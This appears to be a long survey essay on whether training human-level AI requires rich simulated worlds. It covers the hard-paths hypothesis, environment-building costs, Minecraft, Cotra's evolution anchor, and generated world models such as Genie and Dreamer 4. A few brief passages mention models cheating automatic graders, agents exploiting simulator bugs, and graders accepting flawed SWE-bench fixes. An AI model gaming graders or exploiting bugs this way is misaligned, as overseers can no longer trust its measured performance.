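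Real animals provide some evidence against extreme versions of the hard paths hypothesis. Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line, so its evolution in other lines is evidence about how hard it is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. The crow line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the step from primitive nervous systems to brains like these was probably not extraordinarily hard. This evidence doesn't cover the step from crows and elephants to people, which is the step Ngo doubts.

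The timing of evolution gives some limited evidence about that last stretch. Shulman and Bostrom use a model in which intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spread across the whole habitable period. Two are therefore very unlikely to have fallen within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, so there was probably at most one. This counts against any theory that needs a long series of separate lucky breaks in recent human evolution, but it does not rule out a single rare combination of circumstances.

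The model also cannot rule out evolutionary dead ends, which matters for Ngo's argument. Most planets might quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can never develop into human-level intelligence and that fills every niche where a better design might have appeared. The timing of evolution on the successful planets would still look the same. The equivalent in AI would be training that always ends in narrow skills. Shulman and Bostrom accept that such dead ends might affect engineers too, though engineers are better than evolution at starting again.

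### Whether environments hold research back

One critic of Ngo's argument replied that environments were not the bottleneck. Nobody had failed to solve Go because they lacked a program that implemented the rules. Single agents still struggled to master all 57 standard Atari games, but hundreds more games would not have fixed that. OpenAI's Universe, which offered agents a huge range of games and web tasks, had failed for reasons other than a shortage of tasks. Even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on less than one full pass through its dataset. The critic found it hard to imagine researchers having so much computing power that their main problem was inventing tasks difficult enough to use it on.

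Ngo answered that this evidence was irrelevant. Researchers may have had all the environments they needed to make progress on Go and Atari, but the question is whether other environments would have brought them much closer to general intelligence. He accepted that the claim was far weaker for 2020 than for the decades ahead. As a test, he asked whether anyone would know what to train on to get much closer to general AI if the field suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If not, environments would become a bottleneck unless someone worked on them in the meantime.

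Another critic blamed GPT-3's failure to reason on the network's design and suggested that a better network, trained to predict the same text, might learn to reason. Ngo and Shah thought that if a powerful network failed to reason, the more likely explanation was that its task did not require reasoning. Shah cautioned that larger networks of the same type might still learn to reason. GPT-3 had already made both men think that the environment mattered less than they had supposed.

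The first critic's case was strong in 2020 but has weakened since. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers, and reported that by early 2026 creating environments and tasks had become "a key bottleneck" for training frontier models. These environments are mostly copies of software in which a language model practises office work or programming. More faithful copies cost more. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, while a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. Cheap copies often have too many bugs to be useful for training.

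Tasks add to the expense of building a realistic world. Each one needs an automatic grader that the model cannot cheat, which takes many rounds of testing. The task must also be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does. POET likewise selected obstacle courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, but it could measure success by how far a walker got, which is much easier than judging an expense report or a piece of software.

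Ngo's prediction that environments would become scarce has therefore held up well. The evidence for hard paths is less clear, because laboratories buy these environments to improve their models and keep ordering more. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, reads the trend as support for something close to Ngo's hypothesis. He cites one supplier's account of an engineer spending a week building an environment to correct a single observed failure. Reed argues that nobody would need to repair models one failure at a time if general ability came easily from such training. This inference is reasonable, but companies would also pay for targeted practice if general ability were improving and they wanted particular skills sooner.

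### Simple worlds with deep problems

Other sceptics think realism is often the wrong goal. In *DeepMind Lab2D*, Beattie, Köppe and colleagues (2020) introduced software for building flat worlds where pieces move around a grid. They care about environments as much as Clune does, noting that laboratory rodents learn better and grow heavier brains in cages with toys, exercise wheels and more companions. But they don't think a good problem has to look like the real world. Go produces a great deal of complexity and noughts and crosses only a trivial amount, and the number of possible positions does not fully explain the difference. They call this puzzle "the problem problem" and want researchers to study it directly.

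Proponents of this view argue that researchers lose little by using a two-dimensional world instead of a three-dimensional one. The video game Pong is just three moving rectangles, yet it captures something fundamental about table tennis. Researchers who use three-dimensional worlds often simplify them to make learning practical, as in Habitat, where the agent turned in steps of ten degrees. A two-dimensional world is also easier to design, and the researcher can see everything that happens in it.

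One of their examples is Running With Scissors, which turns rock-paper-scissors into a chase. Two agents move around a grid of 16 by 24 squares, each seeing only the five-by-five area around it, and collect rocks, papers and scissors. The round is decided when one agent hits the other with a beam. If v lists the shares of rock, paper and scissors that the attacker holds, and w lists the other agent's shares, the attacker's reward is

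r = vᵀAw

where the matrix A gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the other agent receives −r. An attacker with nothing but paper earns 1 against an opponent with nothing but rock. If each holds 60 per cent of its main item and 20 per cent of each of the others, the attacker earns only 0.16. It pays to commit to one item, but an agent that commits too openly lets its opponent collect the answer to it. Agents can therefore gain by scouting, and by pretending to collect one thing before switching to another. None of this requires realistic graphics, and very little of it exists in the ordinary hand game.

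Speed is the most concrete advantage. On a single processor core, the game ran at 250,000 frames per second with images of 80 by 80 pixels. A billion frames would take a little over an hour, compared with more than five months on SPEAR. The small images explain much of the difference but not all of it, because the game still produced at least 1.6 billion pixels per second, several times the rate of Habitat or SPEAR. Beattie and colleagues trained an agent on the game for several days and found the computation needed for the simulation "entirely negligible". Small laboratories can afford such worlds, whereas in 2020 most three-dimensional simulation with physics was too expensive for many of them.

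The case is strongest for strategy and social behaviour, where the difficulty comes from the other players. It is weaker for skills such as handling objects, because a grid leaves out most of what makes them difficult. Beattie and colleagues say that researchers cannot know in advance whether some feature of a three-dimensional world is crucial to the behaviour they want. That is a good reason to try a simpler world first, but a failure there might be due to something the designer left out. Beattie and colleagues describe flat worlds as a first step towards more realistic ones.

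### The data that a realistic world needs

The journalist Timothy Lee disputes one attraction of virtual worlds, that they can replace slow and expensive experience of the real one. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, he says he thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from computer chess, where programs kept improving long after they had beaten the best human players. A chess program can keep playing itself without outside information because the rules of chess describe the game completely. Most of the real world has no such complete set of rules, and Lee writes that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

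How strong this objection is depends on what the world has to contain. The laws of motion are well known, so a developer who has measured the weight and friction of a box can simulate any number of pushes. The simulation then produces far more experience than the developer needed to take the measurements. But a developer can't predict how a customer or a voter will react from a small set of measurements.

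Reed develops the argument for those cases. For most jobs, he writes, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps someone took to do the work. Learning from it is like trying to learn chess from commentary instead of from games. Computer code is an exception because the text is the product. In his view, simulated practice can't make up for the missing steps if nobody can check the simulation against reality. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test of fixing software. Some of the information also does not exist yet. Nobody knows whether people want a new product until someone offers it to them, so even a perfectly informed simulator could not supply the answer.

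Reed calls parts of this a guess, and he is arguing against the idea that an AI could become superhuman at almost everything without leaving the data centre. Human-level AI requires less, since no person has practised every job. People manage because they learn quickly in new situations, which is also Clune's answer to the gap between simulation and reality.

However, an agent might not treat a simulation as preparation for anything else. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in 2025 why robots gain less from simulators than pilots do, the roboticist Sergey Levine replied that a pilot knows the aim is to fly a real aircraft, with passengers on board, while for a model in training the simulator is just one more thing to master. Reed also argues that to build a quick learner, researchers must compare learning algorithms on a wide range of problems. If all of those problems are simulated,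 they may choose the algorithm that is best at learning simulations.

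## How much work and computing power a rich enough world would take

Shah gave no figures for how hard it would be to simulate a complex enough world, but a critic did, using the example of Minecraft, in which players dig up a landscape of cubic blocks and turn the materials into tools, buildings and machines. By the critic's estimate, the whole game cost at most as much as paying about 25 developers for ten years, and one person wrote its core in two years of spare time. The critic thought that a small, competent team with 10 to 100 million dollars could build a world about as complex as the one in which our ancestors evolved. The budget might even cover custom chips to run the world fast enough.

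### The labour of building a world

Twenty-five developers working for ten years make 250 person-years. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, including equipment and offices, that comes to $50 million, and the critic's full range would pay for 50 to 500 person-years. One person built the core of the game in their spare time, which amounts to a single person-year if spare time meant half a normal working week. Much of the remaining work presumably went into things a researcher could do without, such as versions for different consoles and phones. The $300,000 copy of Slack that Barber and Denain mention would take about one and a half person-years at the same rate.

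Minecraft takes little work to build for its size because its developers program each kind of block once, and the game then generates endless landscapes from them. Realistic worlds often require work on every object. *VLNVerse* (2025), a test for agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, has 263 environments, all made by hand. Every object in them has physical properties such as mass and friction, mirrors reflect the room, and an agent that bumps into something bounces off according to its mass and speed. But VLNVerse also supplies a flat floor map of each building for finding a route, and its developers consider that map sufficient for a general-purpose agent. Much of the handmade realism may therefore be unnecessary for the task.

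The critic's estimate leaves out the costs of extra testing and of searching for a good design. A training world needs more testing than a game because an agent that trains for billions of steps may learn to exploit a bug, whereas people who find one in a game usually carry on playing. The estimate also covers only one world that already exists, but Ngo argued that nobody knows which features a world needs. If a team had to try a hundred designs at $50 million each, it would spend $5 billion, and each design would need a long training run before anyone knew whether it worked. This figure is pessimistic, since variations on one engine would cost much less than new worlds, but finding the right world could easily cost more than building it.

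### Whether Minecraft is complex enough

The estimate is only useful if Minecraft, or something like it, is complex enough to produce human-level AI. One way to check is to compare Minecraft with the eight features that *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) lists for environments, tasks and agents. Four of these mainly describe the world, and Minecraft clearly has two of the four. It has regularities on several time scales, since night falls every twenty minutes while a large building can take weeks. It also has other agents, from monsters to other people, that affect how well a player does.

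The remaining two are more doubtful. Adams and colleagues want the world to be dynamic, and open in the sense that the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events. Minecraft changes constantly, but its developers fixed which blocks exist and which recipes combine them. Players have still used those blocks to build things the developers never included, such as working computers, so the set of things to learn isn't fixed even though the set of blocks is. Adams and colleagues also want objects with a complicated internal structure, but a block of wood in Minecraft is the same all the way through, and a player cannot split it along the grain.

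Failing part of this test doesn't prove that Minecraft is too simple. Adams and colleagues call their list a convenient starting point. They adapted it from earlier work by Laird and Robert Wray, who considered it a challenge in itself to find tasks and environments with all the features at once. Minecraft's appeal to human players is weak evidence that it is rich enough, because people can already talk, plan and copy one another when they start playing. Much of what they do in the game draws on those abilities, which an untrained agent lacks.

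### Christiano's argument about other organisms

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that almost all of the complexity in our ancestors' surroundings came from other organisms. A predator that learns is harder to predict than a river, and a rival of one's own species is harder still. A simulation of evolution already has to include such creatures, and they can serve as one another's surroundings, so this complexity takes no extra computing power.

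That leaves the physical world. Christiano accepted that simulating quantum field theory, the physics that ultimately determines how materials behave, takes enormous computation, but he argued that human intelligence did not depend on the details. An animal needs to learn that things break under stress, and some complicated made-up rule for how they break would teach it about as much as real chemistry. The substitution would fail only once the creatures began to build technology that depends on the true properties of materials, and Christiano argued that "the game is already over" by that point.

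When someone put these arguments to Shah, he replied that he knew of them and disagreed, but had not written up his reasons. There are at least two possible reasons to doubt them. One is that other agents add complexity only where there is something for them to do, as Suarez and colleagues concluded from Neural MMO. The other is that copies of a single evolving agent may be a poor substitute for nature, in which grasses, parasites, prey and predators all evolved in response to one another. Simulating all of these would take extra computing power, and some of them solve hard problems without neurons, as the immune system does when it learns to recognise an infection.

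The other doubt is that technology began well before human intelligence reached its present level. Our ancestors were chipping stone into tools more than two million years ago, when their brains were less than half the size of ours, so the way flint breaks already mattered then. Christiano's argument can still hold if the made-up rules also reward skill. A fictional stone that splits along predictable lines could support toolmaking as well as flint does, but one that shatters at random could not. The rules don't have to match real physics, but someone has to design them well, and that brings back some of the labour the argument seemed to save.

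### Goertzel's requirements

In January 2009 Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, circulated a draft paper titled *What Must a World Be That a Humanlike Intelligence May Develop In It?* It grew out of a plan for a virtual nursery school, described in *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009), where people would teach and test early AI systems roughly as they teach small children. The draft was about what such a school would need to contain. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013) later set out the requirements in detail.

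Naive physics is the set of unwritten theories about the physical world that people pick up from experience. Someone who spreads peanut butter presses the knife harder than for jelly, without knowing any fluid dynamics. Children can learn a lot of naive physics from even very simple toys. In an example from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, a child gets some pins and a rubber band and tries to stretch the band into the shape of a letter T. The child can learn that the band has an inside and an outside, that moving a pin has different effects depending on which side it is on and whether the band is already taut, and that the band can cross over itself. An AI could not learn any of this in a simulator with only rigid blocks.

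Goertzel and colleagues suspect that a virtual world can leave out most details of real materials as long as it keeps certain general features. The table compares their main requirements with what Minecraft offers.

| Requirement | Minecraft |
|---|---|
| Roughly Newtonian physics | Sand and gravel fall, but most blocks stay in the air when a player digs out what is under them |
| Matter in many forms, such as solids, liquids, gases and pastes | Solid blocks, water and lava, but nothing like a paste |
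| Ways to change one form into another | Yes, by fixed rules; a furnace turns ore into metal |
| Flexible handling of matter with solid tools | Tools mostly remove one whole block at a time |
| Rich ways to combine things, such as gluing, tying and mixing | Mostly fixed recipes |
| Rich ways to arrange things, such as liquid in a hollow or cloth over an object | Almost any arrangement of blocks on a grid, including pools of water |
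| Tools for making tools, and eventually machinery | Yes, including logic circuits |
| Other creatures and growing things | Animals, monsters, crops and trees, all with simple behaviour |

Minecraft does better here than its crude looks suggest, and it mostly lacks soft or sticky materials. The larger gap is in the agent's body. Goertzel and colleagues would like an agent to have some equivalent of all the human senses, and they think AI researchers badly underrate touch, which infants use to tell themselves apart from the rest of the world. They want the agent to have skin that feels temperature and friction and is more sensitive in some places than in others, as well as internal sensations such as strain after exercise. A game controller provides almost none of this, and adding it would mean computing contact and heat over the body's whole surface.

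They want varied matter because people think in metaphors drawn from it. An agent that had never poured, mixed or covered anything might still be highly intelligent, they write, but its thinking would be very unlike ours. Their list is therefore more a set of requirements for human-like AI than for human-level AI. An AI that matched people at science and planning but thought in an alien way would meet most definitions of human-level AI, so a world could lack much of what they list and still be rich enough.

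Goertzel and colleagues admit that nobody has a scientific answer to how closely a virtual world's physics must resemble ours. They think an elaborate world of solid blocks might be enough, but that human intelligence might depend on water, dirt, plants and hair more than anyone realises.

### Physics on demand

Ben (2009), who shares Goertzel's first name, replied to Goertzel's announcement on the same mailing list and suggested a way to provide varied matter without programming each material separately. Everything would be made of beads, which are points with mass that can carry properties such as heat and colour. Beads joined rigidly make a solid object, which breaks when enough force snaps the joins. Beads joined flexibly make something like cloth. Beads that attract and repel their neighbours behave as a liquid, and loose, weightless beads behave as a gas. A surface stretched over a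 small group of beads stops other things from passing through.

Because everything consists of beads, a programmer can add a new physical law without rewriting the old ones. Simulating so many beads takes far more computation than treating a chair as one rigid object, but Ben proposed saving some of it by switching each law on only where it matters. For example, the simulator would calculate the spread of heat only while the agent is using the fridge or the fire. He intended the beads as a model for an agent's own reasoning and had not had the resources to explore many laws, so the proposal is only a sketch of how a training world might work.

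If the simulator switches laws off while nobody is looking, it has to work out later what would have happened. For example, if the agent leaves milk on the table and comes back the next day, the milk should be warm. A simple formula for cooling and warming gives the milk's temperature, but working out what happened is much harder when a fire has spread or other agents have been in the room. An agent that learns from an inconsistent world may learn the inconsistencies, for instance that food keeps forever if nobody looks at it.

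### The evolution anchor

The most developed attempt to estimate the computation needed is a 2020 report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Cotra tried to predict when researchers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the report treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to train a general intelligence, and offers six interpretations of that amount. The largest, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

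Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time, Cotra assumes, the typical animal was something like a nematode, a tiny worm. There are about 10²¹ nematodes alive at any moment, and each nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. The total follows by multiplication:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10²⁵ FLOP per second

10²⁵ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

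As a check, Cotra calculated that the seven billion people alive today, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, together perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, close to the worms' total. The anchor's total is about 10¹⁸ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Cotra gave it a 10 per cent weight in the final forecast, and most people who use it treat it as a rough upper limit. If human engineers can design learning systems at least as well as natural selection did, they should not need more computation than it used.

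The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that this total covers only the animals' brains. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and feels, so rerunning evolution also requires computing the world the animal perceives. Similarly, a computer training a Go program has to keep track of the board as well as run the program. Tracking the board takes almost no computing power, but simulating a planet might take a great deal. Sempere mentioned a £1.2 billion British supercomputer, capable of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, that is meant to simulate only the weather.

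Cotra's report had considered this and left out a separate term for the environment. Cotra thought running the agents would probably take more computation than running their world, even if training required a rich simulation. Programs that played video games in 2020 used about as much computation as the games themselves, and larger agents could have played the same games better. Cotra also thought some abstract mathematical worlds might need very little computation and still be rich enough to support great intelligence. Sempere noted that Cotra did not sound very confident about any of this.

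### A computer for every plot of land

One commenter answered Sempere by asking how much world the existing estimate could pay for. If the brains take 10²⁵ FLOP per second, another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment raises the total by 40 per cent, which makes no difference to an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a million. The Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the allowance for each square metre is

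4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 5 × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10⁹ FLOP per second

or, rounded up, 10¹⁰. A plot of 10 by 10 metres would therefore have about 10¹² FLOP per second for its physics and graphics, which the commenter compared to one high-end graphics card. It is also about twice what Sempere estimated for running Minecraft. The commenter thought this was probably enough, and suggested further savings. The planet could be a tenth of the size, with more of it habitable, and the computers could concentrate on the places where the animals are instead of simulating empty desert.

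Sempere doubted that the world would divide so neatly. Animals, water and falling trees cross from one plot to the next, so neighbouring computers would constantly have to exchange information and reconcile what happened at the boundary. A world made of separate rooms would avoid this but would be much less like the Earth. Moving computation to where the animals are could also make the world inconsistent, as with the milk on the table, and keeping a record of every neglected place takes memory. All this communication would also slow the simulation, and the commenter conceded that the delays could make the run take decades even with enough total computing power.

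The worms are a bigger problem. With 10²¹ of them on 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, each plot contains about 200 million, all sharing one graphics card. That leaves each worm 4,000 to 5,000 FLOP per second to compute everything it touches, smells and pushes against, less than the 10,000 its nervous system uses. The commenter calculated that giving every worm its own modest graphics card, with 10¹¹ FLOP per second, would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

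The commenter thought that the worms don't matter much and that one card per human-sized creature would be enough. Ten billion such creatures could have about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. But the 10²⁵ FLOP per second this draws on is the worms' own computation. A researcher who leaves the worms out when calculating the computing power the environment needs should also leave them out of the total available, or else assume a population of ten billion large-brained animals throughout, which is nothing like the history Cotra set out to measure. The calculation shows that 10²⁵ FLOP per second would be enough for a detailed world for large-brained animals, but not that it would be enough for the world in which most of evolution took place.

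### How far the estimates spread

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected attempts to correct Cotra's figure, which differ enormously. Sempere's lowest correction adds 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the computation needed to run a single copy of Minecraft for the whole of evolution, which is less than a trillionth of Cotra's figure. At the other extreme, one blogger calculated that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ times Cotra's figure.

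The forecaster Ege Erdil made another estimate, which doesn't depend on how detailed the world must be. Erdil took all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and calculated that it could have powered 10⁴⁵ FLOP at the lowest energy per operation that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this too high because natural processes waste most of their energy. They recalculated it as if everything on Earth computed as efficiently as a human brain, which gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or as a whole human body, which gives 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Both are slightly below Cotra's total for neurons alone.

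The energy method does not answer Sempere, because it limits only how much computing nature could have done and gives little indication of how much a copy would need. Simulating a waterfall, for example, takes a great deal of arithmetic, even though the waterfall itself performs none. Ahuja and Schmidt also distinguish between what evolution took and what people would need to imitate it, and complain that the critics rarely do.

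They originally planned to improve on Sempere's range by finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours of work. A smaller and simpler world would also need a smaller population, and they would soon have been guessing what might work rather than measuring a process that had worked. The evolution anchor is attractive because evolution has produced intelligence once, and a simplified world of somebody's own design has no such precedent.

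The physicist Jennifer Lin includes the computation needed to simulate bodies, which most of the other estimates overlook. Evolved brains need senses and muscles to connect them to the world, so a simulation has to include at least the relevant parts of these. Lin thought this could take up a significant share of the total computation, but she did not expect it to make the simulation infeasible, given how good virtual reality had become. Cotra gave two reasons why a designed search could need less computation than evolution did. Natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can still die in a flood. Cotra, like Shulman and Bostrom, thought a designed world could test ability more directly.

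### The world's cost beside the agent's

Much of this disagreement comes down to how large the agents' brains are. Sempere's figure for Minecraft, about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, adds together the speeds of the processor and graphics card that one website recommends for the game. Using Cotra's figures for the brains, the cost of the world relative to the cost of the agent is

- for a human-sized brain, 5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 1/2,000
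- for a nematode, 5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴ = 50 million

Giving an agent with a human-sized brain its own copy of Minecraft would add 0.05 per cent to the computing power needed to train it. A world with soft materials, heat and a sense of touch could need 200 times as much computing power as Minecraft and still add only 10 per cent. With worm-sized brains, about 50 million agents would have to share each copy of Minecraft before it used no more computing power than their brains combined.

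The second figure is probably too high, since the recommended machine may run well below its top speed and most of its power goes into drawing sharp pictures for a person, which a blind worm does not need. But even a world that needed a thousandth as much computing power would take 50,000 times as much as one worm's brain. Sempere's objection is therefore weak against a plan that starts with a large neural network and trains it in a world like Minecraft. It is strong against a plan to repeat evolution from the beginning, but few researchers propose that. Even POET, which was inspired by evolution, started with a network designed by people and a ready-made body.

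With large agents, the simulator's share of the computing power may grow over time. Cotra's forecast relies on training methods becoming more efficient, and one critic pointed out that simulators may not improve at the same rate. A method that learns from fewer steps of experience reduces the computing power needed for the agent and the world by the same proportion. But if researchers found a way to run a human-level agent on 10¹² FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁵, and the simulator stayed the same, a private copy of Minecraft would need half as much computing power as the agent, although the total would still be far smaller than before.

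These figures also assume a conventional game engine. A world generated by a large neural network may need as much computation as the agent, or more.

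## Worlds generated by AI models instead of built by hand

A neural network can now generate an entire virtual world, including materials and physical effects that programmers would otherwise design one at a time. In *Ask a Techspert*, a Google researcher describes a ball that starts to roll when someone bumps into it, even though no game engine is running and nobody wrote a rule for the ball. If agents can learn enough in such worlds, much of the kind of work that went into Minecraft, or into VLNVerse's 263 handmade buildings, becomes unnecessary. Developers instead need mainly recordings to train the network and computing power to run it.

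### One frame at a time

A game engine keeps a record of every object in its world. For a glass of milk on a table, the record might include its position, weight and temperature. At each step the engine updates the record according to its rules, then draws the part of the world the agent can see. If the agent leaves the room, the milk stays in the record.

Most generated worlds have no such record. They run as a loop:

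1. A user supplies a picture or a written description, and the network produces the first frame.
2. The agent looks at the frame and chooses an action, such as a step forward.
3. The network takes the action and the frames so far, and predicts the next frame.
4. The new frame joins the history, and the agent acts again.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, write the prediction as

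oₜ₊₁ ~ p(oₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

Here oₜ₊₁ is the next frame, Hₜ is the history of frames and actions, aₜ is the agent's current action, and cₜ is any extra instruction, such as a request for rain. The symbol ~ means the network draws one frame from a range of plausible ones. An ordinary video generator can produce all the frames of a clip together, so that later frames influence earlier ones, but a generated world has to produce frames in order because the agent has not yet chosen its next action.

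The network learns by predicting how recorded videos continue. Ordinary video shows how things move, but to learn what an action does, the network also needs information about what the person or robot did. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive video from recordings labelled with actions, such as a robot's logs. The first Genie model inferred the actions without labels. One part compressed the change between two successive frames into a short code, and another part was trained to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code came to represent the player's action.

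Errors accumulate because the network uses each frame it predicts to predict the next. Suppose, for illustration, that one frame in a thousand contains a mistake that matters, such as a door in the wrong place. A minute at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames, so the chance of a minute without a mistake is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24 per cent. After a mistake, the network also bases its next predictions on a faulty frame.

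The network also has to keep track of objects that leave the picture. When the agent walks out of the room, only old frames show the milk, and the network has to use them to put it back on the table later. The history of frames grows with every step, and the network must search it many times a second. Liu and colleagues add that in many models, things don't change while they are out of sight, so the milk would still be cold the next day. Some developers avoid part of the problem by generating an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, which keeps walls and furniture in place. Google DeepMind considers worlds made frame by frame far more dynamic than these.

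### Genie 3 and Genie 4

In August 2025, Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, its first world model to respond in real time. It generates 24 frames per second in high definition (720p). Its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and it can reproduce what a place looked like up to a minute earlier. This consistency emerged from training and was not programmed in.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It became available to Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie 4 adds sound, including characters who talk, and lets users change the weather, camera angle or characters by typing while the world is running.

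Genie 4 also relies on Google's Gemini models. Gemini Omni, which generates video, keeps the world's look and behaviour realistic. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, explains that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated request into smaller steps and monitors the scene to keep them on track. If the user asks for something unplanned, Gemini revises the steps. The steps act as a kind of script, which helps Genie 4 follow a sequence of events but does not record where every object is.

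It is unclear whether sessions have become longer. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice Genie 3's limit. But Google DeepMind says Genie 4's sessions last about a minute, down from a few minutes for Genie 3.

Google DeepMind has tested both models with agents. It placed SIMA, an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, in worlds from Genie 3 and gave it goals to reach. SIMA sent movement commands, and Genie 3, which was not given the goals, generated the results. This showed that an agent could use a generated world as it would any other, and Google DeepMind later used Genie 3 to train SIMA 2. However, SIMA could do little except move around, while a user could type a request for a new object or a storm.

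In the robot experiment with Genie 4, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. Google DeepMind says this opens up "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". But it is a flawed test of the plan, because if a caption describes the robot picking up a cup, Genie 4 may show a successful grasp even if a real gripper would have slipped. A physics engine would calculate the outcome of the grasp from the forces.

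Google DeepMind lists other limits for Genie 4. Details drift and objects can change or disappear, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around a lot. Text is often illegible unless the user supplied it in the description. The model does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and complex interactions among several users or agents in one world remain a research problem.

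That last limit matters for human-level AI because Christiano's argument that complexity is easy to create depended on other creatures. Many agents can share one record of the world in an ordinary simulator, but in a generated world each agent needs its own stream of frames, consistent with the others. Jack Parker-Holder, one of Genie's developers, told heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* that he saw the greatest potential of world models in social intelligence, or understanding how people behave in unpredictable situations. His team compared the field to language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT.

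### Measuring whether the world obeys

A generated world can look convincing and still respond wrongly to the agent. To measure this problem, *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 world models on 4,900 tasks, but it did not include any Genie models.

Each task gives the model a starting image and a series of camera movements. Software reconstructs the camera's path from the generated video and compares it with the commands. Four of the six types of task cover increasingly complicated movements, from a single step or turn to combinations such as moving diagonally while turning and tilting the camera. The fifth tests memory by sending the camera out and back, so the return journey should show the same places. In the sixth, models that accept exact camera positions have to follow a recorded path.

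No model did well on everything. HY-World 1.5 had the highest average score, 0.79 out of 1, and was also the best at following commands, where scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.75. Memory scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Fang and colleagues conclude that picture quality trades off against control, partly because two of the models are based on ordinary video generators that the researchers also tested.

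| Model | Image quality | Following commands | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| HY-World 1.5, built on it | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| CogVideoX | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AC3D, built on it | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The first pair fits this conclusion. In the second, AC3D lost much of its parent model's image quality and followed these commands slightly worse, although it did best on the separate task with exact camera positions. The scores support the more modest claim that good pictures do not guarantee good control. The memory score is also hard to interpret. It compares frames from the outward journey with frames from the return, so a camera that hardly moved would score well. AC3D had the highest memory score and one of the lowest scores for following commands.

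The benchmark tests only camera movement, not whether a cup falls when an agent pushes it off a table. Fang and colleagues have left long sessions and real-time speed for later work. An agent learning to navigate needs the abilities they tested, but one learning to cook would need many others.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Dreamer 4 shows more directly what an agent can learn in a generated world. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap describe it in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). They wanted an agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. To reach a diamond, a player has to make tools of wood, then stone, then iron. The sequence takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, or about 17 minutes at 20 actions per second.

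Their material was 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded from paid players, including every key press and mouse movement. Training had three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players on particular tasks, such as mining iron, and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
3. The agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. The world model no longer changed at this stage.

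Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of attempts, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning from recordings alone. Agents that only imitated the recordings never found one, so the agent learned something from practising in the generated world that imitation did not provide. But 0.7 per cent is low for a task that experienced players manage routinely.

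The generated Minecraft was reliable only over short stretches. Its memory covered 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. The agent could still learn a 17-minute task because it practised short pieces and learned to estimate how much reward would follow after each one. This works when the recordings contain good starting points for every stage, so a task that no recorded player had come close to completing would be much harder to learn.

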